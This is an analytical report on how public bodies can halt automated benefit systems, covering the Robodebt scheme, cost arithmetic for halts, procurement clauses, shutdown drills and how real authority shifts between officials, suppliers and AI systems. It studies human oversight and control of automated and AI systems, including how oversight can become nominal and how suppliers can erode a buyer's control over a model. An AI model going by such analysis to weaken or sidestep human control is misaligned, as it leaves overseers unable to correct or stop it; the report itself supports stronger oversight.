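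By the end of 2016, the government could no longer use lack of information as an excuse for continuing Robodebt. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) recounts that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by then, but the government persisted with it for almost three more years. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, published a report on the scheme in 2017 that did not raise the concerns about its legality. The commission later concluded that this omission "gave the scheme a veneer of legitimacy", according to The Canberra Times. An outside review that avoids the main question can be worse than no review, because officials can use it to answer their critics.

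The scheme ended in 2019. A university student had challenged her debt in the Federal Court with help from a legal aid office, and the solicitor-general, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that the scheme was unlawful. Renee Leon, who then headed Human Services, told the commission that she took the advice to her minister, Stuart Robert, and proposed an apology. She testified that he replied, "We will double down." Robert rejected her account and said that he gave the advice to the prime minister within hours. InDaily's *Morrison Govt minister denies dismissing advice that robodebt was illegal* (2023) reports both versions, and Leon's evidence that she herself ended the use of averaging because the government was delaying the decision.

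In November 2019, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts from averaging alone. Later that month, the court set aside a debt in a second case, brought by Deanna Amato. Perez counts this order as the one that halted the system, but the government had already stopped raising debts from averaging alone.

Stopping the scheme was technically easy, since the department only had to stop using one method of calculation. Ministers could have ended it at any time, and if Leon's account is right, so could the head of the department. But they were not obliged to act on any particular fact. Legal advice could stay in another department, and a tribunal ruling for one person cancelled only that person's debt. Front-line staff saw the effects, but Macdonald writes that some who raised concerns felt silenced and left. Stopping also meant admitting that the earlier debts were probably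 unlawful, and in 2020 the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which would help information reach people who can act on it. It recommended that departments finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they have not, that important tribunal decisions go to senior officials, and that managers respond to feedback from front-line staff. The commission also asked the government to consider a body that could monitor and audit automated decisions. None of the recommendations would give that body, or anyone else, a new power to halt a scheme. An auditor that identified a similar scheme early would still have to persuade the department to end it.

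M-25-21 would probably not have covered Robodebt either. Its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, and Robodebt's income averaging was such a rule. A right to halt a system should therefore cover any automated decision, whether or not the software counts as AI.

### How much evidence is enough

Regulators often have to order a halt before anyone knows the cause of the problem. In March 2019, the US aviation authority grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second fatal crash, yet it was the last of the world's main regulators to do so. When delay could kill hundreds of people, weak evidence is enough to justify a halt. In a benefits office, the harm from a needless halt is closer in size to the harm from a late one, so both are worth estimating.

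Suppose an update doubles the errors among automatic decisions from 330 to 660 a month, which adds 16.5 errors per working day. At £500 each, the extra errors cost £8,250 a day. Halting all automatic decisions delays 425 decisions a day. Suppose each day of waiting costs an applicant £5 on average, and the system clears the queue as soon as it restarts.

If the halt lasts d days, claims from the first day wait d days, those from the next day wait one day less, and so on. The total cost of waiting is £5 × 425 × d(d + 1)/2. The office pays this whether or not the fault is real, so a halt makes sense only if the probability of a fault, multiplied by the cost of the resulting errors, exceeds the cost of waiting.

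| Length of halt | Cost of waiting | Cost of errors avoided if the fault is real | Probability of a fault that justifies the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | £2,125 | £8,250 | 26% |
| 3 days | £12,750 | £24,750 | 52% |
| 6 days | £44,625 | £49,500 | 90% |
| 10 days | £116,875 | £82,500 | None |

The cost of waiting grows faster than the benefit, so from the seventh day a full halt does more harm than this fault, even if the office is certain that the fault exists. The office should stop everything briefly while it looks for the problem, then narrow the halt to the claims affected. Holding only denials is often a good compromise, because people who don't qualify lose little by hearing so a week later. The figures depend heavily on the £5 cost of a day's wait. If it is £10, a one-day halt is justified only if the probability of a fault is at least 52%.

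To estimate that probability, the office can use its monthly sample of 100 automatic decisions, which normally contains about four errors. By chance alone, the sample will contain seven or more errors in 9% of months and nine or more in under 2%. If the error rate has doubled, those chances rise to 67% and 37%. If such a fault occurs in one month out of 20, seven or more errors mean a 27% chance of a fault, just enough to justify a one-day halt. Nine or more mean a 55% chance, which justifies three days. An office that always waits for nine errors will miss most of these faults in the first month, and each extra month that a fault continues costs £165,000.

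Some faults appear sooner in figures that need no review. If the update overstates incomes, the extra errors are all wrong denials, and the share of denials might rise from 30% to 34%. Chance rarely moves that share by more than two points over a week's 2,125 automatic decisions, so the office would notice within days. A fault that produced equal numbers of wrong awards and wrong denials would not change the share, so the office still needs the sample.

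Neither check would have caught Robodebt if the reviewers had applied the same averaging rule as the software. Stopping a system from applying an unlawful rule requires a legal trigger. For example, once a government lawyer advises in writing that a rule is unlawful, or a tribunal finds that it is, the system could stop applying the rule after ten working days unless a named official gives signed reasons for continuing. The official could still make the wrong choice, but could not later claim to have been unaware of the advice or finding.

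The scope of a halt should match the evidence. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A court blocked what it called a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government then issued a second order to the same effect. Perez notes that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and two drilling firms later went bankrupt. The benefits office would make the same mistake if it stopped all 10,000 claims because the system misreads foster carers' allowances.

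### Whether front-line staff should hold the power

Front-line staff often see a problem first, but may misjudge how widespread it is. A reviewer who finds three bad denials in a morning can't tell whether the system has failed or the cluster is chance. Reviewers also see only low-confidence cases, so the people who answer the phones are more likely to hear about a fault in high-confidence decisions.

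After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required petroleum refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown because of a process hazard, and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. This works when the operator is nearby and listens, but in Robodebt the people in charge could ignore staff who objected.

A stronger provision would give any reviewer or call handler the right to stop automatic denials until the end of the next working day. A duty manager would then have to lift or extend the halt, with written reasons. If the manager did nothing, the halt would continue. Victorian railways had a similar rule. A driver who ran over a detonator, a small warning charge on the rail, had to stop and treat the lack of any further signal as a sign of danger.

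The obvious drawback is false alarms. One British train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of emergency alarms in a year. Office staff are easier to identify than train passengers, so pranks are less of a worry than honest mistakes. If staff wrongly halted the system ten times a year and each halt cost as much as a full one-day stop, the total would be £21,250 a year. Catching one doubled error rate a month earlier would save £165,000, so one such catch every seven years would cover the cost of the false alarms.

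Staff may well use the power too little. Pilots must abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, and they have the authority and training to do so, yet a study that Perez cites found that they do it only about 3% of the time. A benefits reviewer with a queue of applicants and an impatient manager is unlikely to do better. Protection from reprisals and regular practice would help. The office should also let the statistical triggers stop automatic denials by themselves, so that a halt doesn't always depend on one employee's willingness to act.

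## Contract terms and tests that make a halt workable

A manager with the legal right to halt the benefits system may still be unable to do it. Suppose the supplier hosts the system for £30,000 a month under a three-year contract. The fee continues during a halt, so the office pays £1,500 for each working day without the system. Most of the staff who used to decide claims by hand have left. The only off switch is in the supplier's control panel, so the office has to phone a support line and ask someone to use it.

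For a right to halt to be workable, the office also needs contract terms on payment, a fallback that works, and a switch it can operate itself.

### Who pays when the work stops

US federal agencies can stop using a system, order the supplier to stop work, or end the contract with or without blaming the supplier.

| Step | What stops | What the agency usually pays |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension of use | The agency's use of the system | The normal fee, unless the contract reduces it |
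| Stop-work order | All or part of the supplier's work, for up to 90 days or longer if the supplier agrees | The supplier's reasonable costs from the stoppage |
| Termination for cause | The contract, because the supplier failed to perform | Only for services it has accepted; the supplier may owe damages |
| Termination for convenience | The contract, without any fault by the supplier | For the work done, plus the reasonable costs of ending the contract |

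Most people take "halt" to mean suspending use of a system. An agency can suspend use quickly and resume it easily, but this saves no money on a fixed subscription.

A stop-work order is slower. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is the main rulebook for federal purchases. Its clause *52.242-15 Stop-Work Order* (2026) allows only the contracting officer, who manages the contract, to issue the order, and requires it to be in writing. The order stops the supplier's work, which may include storing the records and repairing the fault, so it should cover only the faulty function. Before it expires, the officer must cancel it, terminate the contract or get the supplier to agree to an extension. The FAR also requires the government to cover reasonable costs from the stoppage, even if it then terminates the contract for the supplier's default.

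The Code of Federal Regulations' *42.1305 Contract clauses* makes the stop-work clause optional in negotiated contracts for services, so an agency may not be able to order a halt if no one included the clause. The similarly named Suspension of Work clause is for construction and architect-engineer contracts.

Termination is a poor response to a suspected fault, because the agency can't easily undo it. To terminate for cause, the agency also has to show that the supplier broke a promise. If the supplier promised only "appropriate accuracy", a doubled error rate may not be a breach. If it isn't, the agency can terminate only for convenience and has to pay the supplier's costs. Under the standard commercial terms, the agency also has to pay those costs if it terminates for cause and a court later finds that it had no good reason.

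These rules are changing. The stop-work wording above is the codified text from March 2026, but agencies have also been using interim versions from a government-wide rewrite of the FAR. In June 2026 the FAR Council proposed permanent replacements for twenty parts of the regulation, according to Pillsbury's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026). One proposal would give suppliers 90 days instead of a year to submit their claims after a termination for convenience. It would not reduce the information they must provide, as Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Proposes 90-Day Deadline for Termination Settlement Proposals* (2026) notes. Agencies would therefore learn sooner how much ending a contract will cost. Contract drafters should copy the version their agency currently uses.

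### What the final US clause adds

The General Services Administration's final AI clause for large language models (LLMs) says more about operating a system.

The clause lets the government "suspend use of the LLM at any time", as Will reported, so the agency doesn't have to prove a fault first. The June draft tied suspension to performance problems. Suspension is also useful when the agency must give a supplier time to fix a breach before terminating for cause, as the June draft required, according to Crowell & Moring. But the agency has to specify which official may order a suspension and the conditions for a restart, because the quoted sentence includes neither.

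The government may also run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor it chooses, such as calibration, and the supplier must make its best efforts to provide the tools. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, adds that these tests can use the system as the supplier has configured it for the agency's staff. This matters because a demonstration version may lack the agency's own instructions and data, and a fault could lie in either.

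The supplier must notify the government within seven calendar days of identifying a material change that increases bias, degrades performance or truthfulness, or weakens safeguards. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the supplier evaluated it and what harm the supplier found. If an update doubles the benefits system's errors, the office issues about 80 extra wrong decisions in those seven days. The office still needs its own checks because the seven days start only when the supplier identifies the problem. For a material violation of the clause itself, the deadline is 72 hours, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

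Planned replacements get more time. Before the supplier retires a model, it must use reasonable efforts to let the agency run the successor alongside it for at least 30 days, or 15 for a minor version. Zava warns that "reasonable efforts" is not a guarantee. The agency also needs to have its test cases ready for the period to be useful. The benefits office's reviewers would need longer than 30 days to decide 1,000 claims afresh, but with a recent set of claims already decided, they could test the successor in a day or two.

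A reseller has weaker duties when another firm controls the retirement date. It must pass on that firm's notice within five business days and make its best efforts to provide the successor once it is available. Vendors can also withdraw the test tools. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation service to close on 30 November 2026, the same day Anthropic retired one of its own models.

If the government terminates for cause, the supplier's liability for decommissioning costs is capped at 25% of the value of the affected order. If an agency spends $150,000 removing a system bought under a $400,000 order, the supplier pays at most $100,000 and the agency pays the rest. The cap makes bidding less risky for small suppliers, but an agency whose system is expensive to remove has to budget for costs above the cap before it signs.

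At the end of the contract, the supplier must permanently delete government data, including copies and backups, unless the agency directs otherwise in writing. An office that still faces appeals should export its decision records first.

### Europe's model clauses and their empty annexes

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) form a schedule that a public body can attach to its main contract. Their oversight article, which closely follows the AI Act, requires the supplier to enable the people overseeing the system to override it, stop it with a button, understand its limits and watch for automation bias. A contract can make these duties binding from delivery, before the Act does. The buyer can also apply them to software that doesn't count as AI under the Act, such as the averaging rule in Robodebt.

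A supplier that has reason to think the system breaches the clauses must correct it immediately. The buyer may audit the supplier once a year and after any substantial modification. A supplier that fails to fix the defects by the deadline in the audit report is automatically in default. The buyer pays for the auditor, and for the supplier's costs unless the audit finds a failure.

These clauses are stronger than the US clause on design but weaker on halting the system. They require the supplier to provide a stop button but don't specify who may press it, whether the fee continues, how the work gets done in the meantime or when the system may restart. Real-time access to the logs is optional, although an office investigating a fault would need it immediately. The supplier also judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so a buyer with a lower tolerance for risk has to write its own limit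 into the contract.

The article on accuracy in the EU model clauses refers to Annex G, which contains only a heading and the instruction "Describe here the required levels of accuracy." Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, calls the article "an empty shell". He expects buyers with little expertise to copy an industry standard, negotiate the annex with the supplier or ask bidders to propose their own figures, all of which leave the supplier's side in control. He argues that buyers who could fill in the annexes well would hardly need the clauses, and he wants a library of developed options for each annex.

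When the Commission published the 2023 version of the clauses, it warned that they "need to be customized to each specific contractual context". They leave acceptance, payment and liability to the main contract. The commentary accompanying the 2025 update also acknowledges that the clauses are not a full agreement.

The Commission is right that no single accuracy level suits both a benefits system and a medical scanner, but it could have included a worked example without making the numbers binding. For the benefits office, Annex G might require the system to decide at least 80% of 1,000 recent claims by itself and get no more than 5% of those wrong. The system in the office's calibration test decided 85% and got 3.9% of them wrong, so it would pass with some margin. An equally good system would fail by chance about one time in 20, and one with twice the error rate would almost never pass.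 Requiring 95% coverage and 3.5% errors would exclude the system the office wants to buy.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency also publishes model AI clauses. They cover purchases of AI systems and suppliers that use AI while providing another service. The second case matters here because an office can't halt a system it doesn't know its contractor is using.

### When the halt comes from outside

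Some halts come from a government order. In June 2026, Anthropic received a directive on a Friday afternoon and took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline the same day. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported that the company had released Fable widely only that week and that the directive did not specify the security concerns. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but argued that this order lacked a transparent and fair process.

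Access returned in stages. *Trump Administration Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic's AI Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Anthropic planned to restore Fable from 1 July, with Mythos to follow. For comparison, Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice when it retired an older model in November.

In *US government order forces commercial suspension of two frontier AI models*, Baker McKenzie lawyer Brian Hengesbaugh advises organisations to plan for models becoming unavailable. For the benefits office, the plan has to start with staff. When the system returns after 12 working days, it can process the 5,100 undecided claims, but at the usual rate it will pass 15% of them, or 765, to reviewers who are already fully occupied. The reviewers will need another 255 hours to clear them. The continuity plan should therefore include paid overtime after the outage as well as during it.

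Deciding every claim by hand during the outage would take about 24 extra reviewers, which no office can keep in reserve. The office might instead make interim payments. If 30% of applicants don't qualify and a wrong payment costs £250, paying everyone costs an average of £75 per claim. The average wait is 6.5 working days, so an interim payment is worthwhile only for someone who loses more than about £11.50 a day by waiting. That would include an applicant facing eviction, but not most others.

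The contract should also provide for a substitute model. An older model from the same developer would have been enough in June, since the order covered only two models, but a broader order could remove all of that developer's models. A model from another developer is safer but needs its own calibration test and threshold. The office should run that test before an outage and check that the substitute doesn't depend on the same hosting firm.

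The contract needs an explicit term on payment during a halt. The standard US commercial terms excuse a supplier when a government order beyond its control prevents it from performing, so the buyer can't terminate for cause. Unless the contract suspends the fee, the two sides may argue over whether the buyer owes it.

The supplier should tell the office within hours about any order or withdrawal. The five business days that the US clause allows a reseller would be too long if the model became unavailable the same day. The office should also receive a daily copy of all open claims in a format it can read without the supplier's software. Otherwise, it could lose access to the files along with the model.

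### A sample requirement

The benefits office could put the following terms in its contract. The figures fit this office and would need changing elsewhere.

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Threshold | The system decides a claim alone only at a confidence of 0.88 or more. Only the office can change this figure. |
| Hand-over | Every other claim reaches a reviewer within one hour, with the complete file. No letter goes out until the reviewer decides, however long that takes. |
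| Who may halt | Any reviewer or call handler can stop automatic denials until the end of the next working day. The duty manager can extend that halt or stop any other function. A halt takes effect within five minutes, without help from the supplier. |
| Safe state | Existing payments continue, unsent letters stay in the queue, and new applicants learn that their claims are pending. |
| Fallback | Within one working day, reviewers can open, decide and pay claims with the model switched off. The supplier sends the office a daily copy of all open claims. |
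| Records | The office holds its own log of every output, with the model version and confidence score, and of every hand-over, override and halt, with the person, time and reason. It keeps the log for a year after the last possible appeal. |
| Restart | The supplier explains the cause in writing and lists every earlier decision that the fault may have affected. The system passes a test on the affected claims. A named official with no responsibility for processing targets then approves the restart, which begins with a tenth of claims. |
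| Payment | From the second working day of a halt, the office pays nothing for the halted function if the supplier or the model developer caused the halt, and half the normal fee otherwise. |

The switch should control something the office runs itself, such as the server that releases letters and payments. The office can then stop a wrong denial from reaching anyone even when the supplier's control panel is down. The supplier's own switch is still useful because it stops the system from producing more decisions that someone would have to sort through later.

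The restart term covers past decisions because a halt doesn't correct them. If the fault began three weeks before anyone noticed it, about 6,400 automatic decisions would have gone out in that time, and the office would need to know which to reopen.

Having the office pay half the fee when the supplier isn't at fault is a compromise. If the office paid nothing, bidders would probably raise their prices to cover the risk of a needless halt, but if it paid in full, the manager would again have a reason to hesitate before ordering a halt.

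### Testing each part

**Planted low-confidence cases** test the threshold and the hand-over. The office takes 60 old claims that scored well below 0.88 in the calibration test and submits them as new. Claims that scored near the cut-off are less suitable, because a language model may score the same claim differently on a second run. All 60 should reach a reviewer within the hour. If they all do, the office can be 95% confident that the system mishandles fewer than 5% of such claims. Showing that it mishandles fewer than 1% would take about 300 claims with no failures.

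Reviewers should leave ten of the planted claims unopened for two weeks. If the system sends a letter for any of them, its default when reviewers don't respond is wrong. The office should also raise the threshold to 0.95 for an hour and submit claims that scored about 0.92, to check that the setting controls what the system does.

A timed shutdown drill tests the halt, the safe state and the restart. A reviewer should run it on an ordinary afternoon without warning the supplier, and measure the time from the decision to stop the system until the last automatic letter has left. The system makes roughly one automatic decision a minute, so a five-minute halt lets about five more through, while a halt that takes two hours of phone calls would let through more than 100.

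Before the drill, the office adds 20 planted claims to the queue, some of them with finished letters waiting to go out. None of those letters should leave during the halt. Staff should also check that existing payments continue, that the log records who ordered the halt, and that the system doesn't lose a claim or decide it twice after the restart. A half-hour drill delays about 30 genuine decisions, which does very little harm. The office should repeat the drill with the duty manager on leave and with the supplier's control panel unavailable, because a real fault could happen under either condition.

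Running on the fallback for a week tests whether staff can still do the work without the system. Switching the system off completely for five days would delay 2,125 decisions, at a cost of about £32,000 in waiting. A trial with one claim in ten would cost around £8,500. Reviewers would decide 250 claims from start to finish without the model, about 213 of which they would not normally see, at £40 for each extra review.

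The trial should include issuing payments by hand, because a missing password or an outdated form is most likely to cause trouble at that step. The trial also tests whether a review takes 20 minutes, as assumed. If reviewers need 30 minutes without the system's summary of the file, they can decide only 600 claims during a 12-day outage instead of 900. Meanwhile, the model can score the same 250 claims without anyone seeing the results, which gives the office new data on the model's accuracy.

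To test the records, an auditor who wasn't involved in the drill should try to reconstruct it from the log alone, including who stopped what, when, and which claims the halt affected. For AI agents, the US clause requires a summary of the intermediate steps that the system records. Zava suggests retrieving a summary during a pilot to see what is missing.

### What a small buyer can obtain

Most of the tests need no special contract terms. Any office can plant old claims, practise a shutdown and spend a week working by hand, provided the supplier's terms don't forbid test data. It can usually put its own switch between the system and the outgoing post, and it can keep its own log by saving each output as it arrives. A town with two reviewers might test 20 claims instead of 60 and work by hand for a day instead of a week, which would still expose a switch that doesn't work.

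Other terms depend on bargaining power. Small purchases usually come with the vendor's standard terms, as Johnson and colleagues found in US cities. Still, a supplier may well agree to a daily export, prompt notice of model changes and a threshold that the buyer controls, because it can offer these to every customer at little extra cost. A lower fee during a halt is harder to get. A small office could ask for a monthly contract instead, to limit its losses. Zava recommends borrowing the structure of the US clause without assuming the same bargaining power.

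A small buyer has almost no chance of controlling the model developer. It can't stop the developer from retiring a model or ensure that it will get advance notice of a government order, and a reseller can't promise either on the developer's behalf. The buyer is also unlikely to have 1,000 freshly decided claims to test each update. Several towns that use the same product could share a set of test claims and a few trained reviewers, though each would still have to check that its own applicants resemble those in the set.

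## How these requirements divide authority between people and systems

With the right contract terms, officials in a benefits office can reject any decision the AI system makes and stop the whole system, but they don't necessarily decide the claims themselves.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. For example, a company's top executives have formal authority over its divisions but often rubber-stamp their projects. A superior can reverse a subordinate, but has little reason to do so when the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same result. Real authority therefore tends to go to whoever has the information.

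In their model, the superior learns the facts of a case with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. The subordinate has real authority when only the subordinate knows the facts, which happens with probability (1 − E) × e. The benefits system produces a recommendation for every claim, so e is 1. If reviewers properly read 1,500 of 10,000 files, E is 0.15 and the system has real authority over 85% of claims.

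The superior's gain from reading a file is (1 − αe) × B, where B is the value of a right decision and α is the share of that value the superior can expect from accepting a recommendation unread. If an update raises the system's accuracy from 94% to 98%, the gain from reading the file on a £500 decision falls from £30 to £10. The superior then has less reason to read it, so a better system gains real authority without any change to the contract. Urgency has a similar effect, because a superior who is short of time checks only briefly.

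Athey, Bryan and Gans, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, weigh the benefit of an AI's better choices against the need to keep people motivated to learn about their cases. An organisation that needs this effort from people is more likely to leave the decision with them, and even to invest less in making the AI reliable. A benefits office is unlikely to buy a worse system on purpose, but it could withhold the AI's recommendation on some claims so that reviewers have to work out the answer themselves.

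The subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's model has personal aims, such as easier work or a better career. Software has no such aims, although the firms that build and sell it do. "The system has real authority" is therefore shorthand for "the system's output determined the result, and no informed official chose it."

Counting overrides is an imperfect way to measure real authority. Aghion and Tirole note that subordinates hold back proposals they expect their superior to reject. Similarly, if the supplier retrains the benefits system every month on the reviewers' decisions, overrides will become rare because the system increasingly recommends what reviewers would have chosen. Overrides would also be rare if reviewers had stopped reading the recommendations, and the override log can't distinguish between the two.

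### What a power to block leaves out

The usual argument that officials remain in charge has two premises: a public decision needs a person who answers for it, and whoever can block a decision has authority over it. Since the contract lets officials block any output, it follows on this argument that officials decide.

Requiring an accountable person is reasonable, but it doesn't show who made the decision. A minister, for example, is accountable for thousands of letters that other people wrote. British law now also lets public bodies automate many significant decisions, as long as applicants can have a person review the case afterwards.

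Officials can also block only the outputs that reach them. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) treats authority as specific to each action, such as recommending, approving, stopping or reassigning. For example, a reviewer may have the authority to reject a denial but not to change the order of the queue.

An official who can block a system's decision doesn't necessarily have authority over it. An official who hasn't read a file has no basis for blocking it, so the power goes unused. Even one who has read it may have little choice. Suppose the system proposes paying an applicant £60 a week and the official thinks £90 is correct. With only a veto, the official can allow the £60 or leave the applicant with nothing until someone else decides. Most would probably allow it, and the system would have set the amount. A power to override solves this problem, but only for files that someone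 reads.

### Three contracts with the same veto

Suppose the office can choose among three contracts for the same system. Under all three, an official may veto any output and decide the claim personally, without asking a supervisor.

- **The veto contract:** every output takes effect after ten days unless an official vetoes it.
- **The approval contract:** no output takes effect until an official approves it.
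- **The threshold contract:** outputs with at least 90% confidence take effect after ten days unless an official vetoes them, and the rest wait for approval.

As in the earlier examples, the system gets 6% of claims wrong, while reviewers get 4% wrong and have time to read 1,500 files a month properly. Under the veto and approval contracts, reviewers take files in the order they arrive.

| Contract | Claims that a person reads | Claims that take effect unread | Wrong decisions a month |
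|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | 1,500 | 8,500 | 570 |
| Approval, if officials approve only what they have read | 1,500 | None; 8,500 wait | 60 |
| Approval, if officials clear the queue | 1,500 | 8,500 | 570 |
| Threshold | 1,500 | 8,500 | 390 |

Under the veto contract, the system alone settles 8,500 claims and gets 510 of them wrong, although officials had the right to stop every mistake. Aghion and Tirole use the term "contingent delegation" for a similar arrangement, in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the superior can step in later at a cost. The superior then intervenes only when the mistake costs more than the intervention. If correcting a letter already sent takes £80 of staff time, an official who discovers a £50 overpayment has a reason to leave it alone.

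The approval contract formally gives officials the most power, since no decision takes effect without their approval. If they read every file before approving it, the queue grows by 8,500 claims a month and reaches 102,000 after a year. Those applicants go without money, as they would if the office had denied their claims, but they have no decision to appeal. If a manager tells the reviewers to clear the queue, they approve 8,500 files unread, and the applicants get the same decisions as under the veto contract. The only difference is that 510 wrong decisions now carry an official's approval.

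The threshold contract produces fewer errors because reviewers see the claims that the system is most likely to get wrong. But whoever set the threshold also decided which claimants the remaining errors affect. The foster carers' claims, for example, never reach a reviewer. That person's choice of 90% determined how 8,500 claims a month are handled, while a reviewer takes 20 minutes to decide one. If 90% was the supplier's default and nobody at the office changed it, someone at the supplier made that choice.

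Officials have the same right to veto under all three contracts, but real authority shifts between the parties depending on what happens when an official doesn't respond. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) complain in *Humanwashing* that the phrase "human in the loop" hides this sort of difference, including whether a machine acts unless someone halts it or waits for a positive instruction. All three contracts would satisfy a tender that asked for a human in the loop.

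An office can also set different defaults for different outputs. It could let awards take effect immediately but hold denials for review, since a wrong denial does more harm. If the system recommends denying 30% of 10,000 monthly claims, reviewers would have to read 3,000 files a month. The office would need twice as many reviewers, which is expensive but costs far less than having them read every file.

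### How oversight can shift the blame

Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found that people mostly can't do the job the policies give them, and that the promise of oversight makes faulty systems look acceptable. One of his examples is a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consider a proprietary risk score at sentencing, partly because they remained free to disagree with it. That freedom did not ensure that judges could tell when the score was wrong.

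Green also argues that these policies shift blame from the agencies and suppliers that chose the system to the front-line staff who use it. Under the approval contract, a supplier accused of causing 510 wrong decisions could reply that an official had approved every one.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the human operator nearest to an automated system can take the blame for an accident. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

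Her main historical case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also ignored filters that kept clogging. The operators made the accident worse, but they acted on the information the plant's designers had given them.

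The pattern recurred in 2018, when a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software failed to recognise her correctly, and the car's factory-installed automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving. The safety driver behind the wheel may have been looking down. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges.

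Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the technicians could not have known about the fault, and that the accidents became public only after months of investigation. She expects blame to fall on operators mostly in the immediate aftermath of a well-publicised accident. Wrong benefit decisions usually come to light slowly, so the officials who review them may be less likely to be blamed than safety drivers are. But an approval log records which official approved each wrong decision, which makes that official easy to blame.

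Elish writes about public blame, not legal liability, but a contract can help with both. The log should record whether the reviewer opened the file and for how long. If nobody opened it, the letter to the applicant should say that the decision was automatic. This would also keep the office from claiming human review when someone had only signed off on the system's decision.

### Requiring evidence that oversight works

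Green would require an agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and to provide evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public or its representatives would then review the case and approve or reject it. This would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which can currently promise oversight and leave others to discover that it doesn't work.

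The three contracts show what such evidence might look like. Under the threshold contract, the system gets 270 of the 1,500 low-confidence claims wrong and reviewers reduce that to 60, so oversight works for those claims. When officials clear the queue under the approval contract, they approve 8,500 claims unread, and oversight corrects no errors in those claims. An agency that had to report both figures would struggle to defend the approval contract.

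One difficulty is agreeing on how to test whether oversight works. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) shares Green's concern that oversight can create an illusion of control, and calls for clear roles and ways to evaluate effectiveness, but warns that compliance criteria are hard to make testable. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) suggests judging oversight by whether it reduces risk, and looks for the causes of success or failure in the system's design, the person and their working environment. Risk is fairly easy to measure in a benefits office, where most claims have a right answer, but harder to measure for a system that prioritizes hospital patients, because experts may disagree about what counts as an error.

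Evidence gathered before adoption may also go out of date, for example when experienced staff leave. Approval should therefore expire, perhaps after two years, unless reviewers still catch planted errors in a new test.

*Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) raises a more serious objection, that a machine's flaws alone do not justify human oversight because people may not do any better. This partly supports Green, who also wants evidence that oversight helps, but it counts against any rule that requires evidence only for the new system. Nobody may ever have tested the manual process it would replace, and that process's delays and mistakes harm applicants. The agency should have to measure the existing process too, and the public should see both results.

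A council that must give public approval to 60 algorithms in one evening has too little time to examine each one, as does a reviewer with 8,500 files. It will probably approve whatever staff recommend. The council would do better to examine the three or four systems that can do the most harm and leave the rest to an auditor.

### When people are the source of the error

Some critics worry about the opposite, that officials will make a good system worse. Governments often adopt algorithms to treat like cases alike, and then ask officials to override the output when a case seems special. Green acknowledges the tension between these aims. Overrides can bring back the inconsistency and bias that the system was meant to reduce, as happened in the Kentucky courts.

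Wilson and colleagues cite Vaccaro and colleagues' review of more than a hundred studies of people working with AI. On average, people and AI together performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses came in decision tasks. Adding a person lowered performance when the AI was better than people, but the combination did better than either alone when it wasn't. So if an office keeps the same human oversight while its AI system improves, that oversight could go from raising accuracy to lowering it.

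The benefits office is close to that point for its high-confidence claims. The system gets 330 of the 8,500 wrong. If the office hired enough reviewers to decide all of these claims, the reviewers would get about 340 wrong. Total accuracy would barely change, but the errors would fall on different people. About 4 of the 100 foster carers would get a wrong decision instead of 30, and more applicants with simpler claims would get one.

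Consistent decisions are not always fair. A system that misreads foster carers' allowances can wrong most carers in the same situation, whereas human reviewers' mistakes are more scattered. But consistent mistakes are easier to find and fix. Once someone notices the error, the office can correct the rule and reopen every affected claim. If 20 reviewers each misunderstand a different rule, the office has to find and retrain them one by one. Relying on this advantage is dangerous, though, because Robodebt's error was just as consistent and still continued for years.

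The sensible division for this office is to send all foster carers' claims to reviewers, whatever the confidence score, and let the system decide most other high-confidence claims. Some applicants also want a person to hear them out, which matters alongside accuracy, but they don't get that from a reviewer who approves their file without reading it.

### Who controls the model

If real authority lies with whoever sets thresholds and defaults, a government may lose some of it to its suppliers. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, take up this problem after the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. They define decision sovereignty as a state's control over six things:

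- which outputs may inform which actions;
- how tasks pass between models, fallbacks and reviewers;
- which version of a model runs, and when it changes;
- when the system refuses a task or escalates it;
- the logs and other records;
- final approval of an action.

A supplier with no right to command can still weaken this control by building restrictions into a model, updating it, threatening to withdraw it, or withholding information about its behaviour. Staff may also gradually adjust their expectations to fit a familiar product. A commander can then approve every action but still choose only from options that the supplier's model has shaped.

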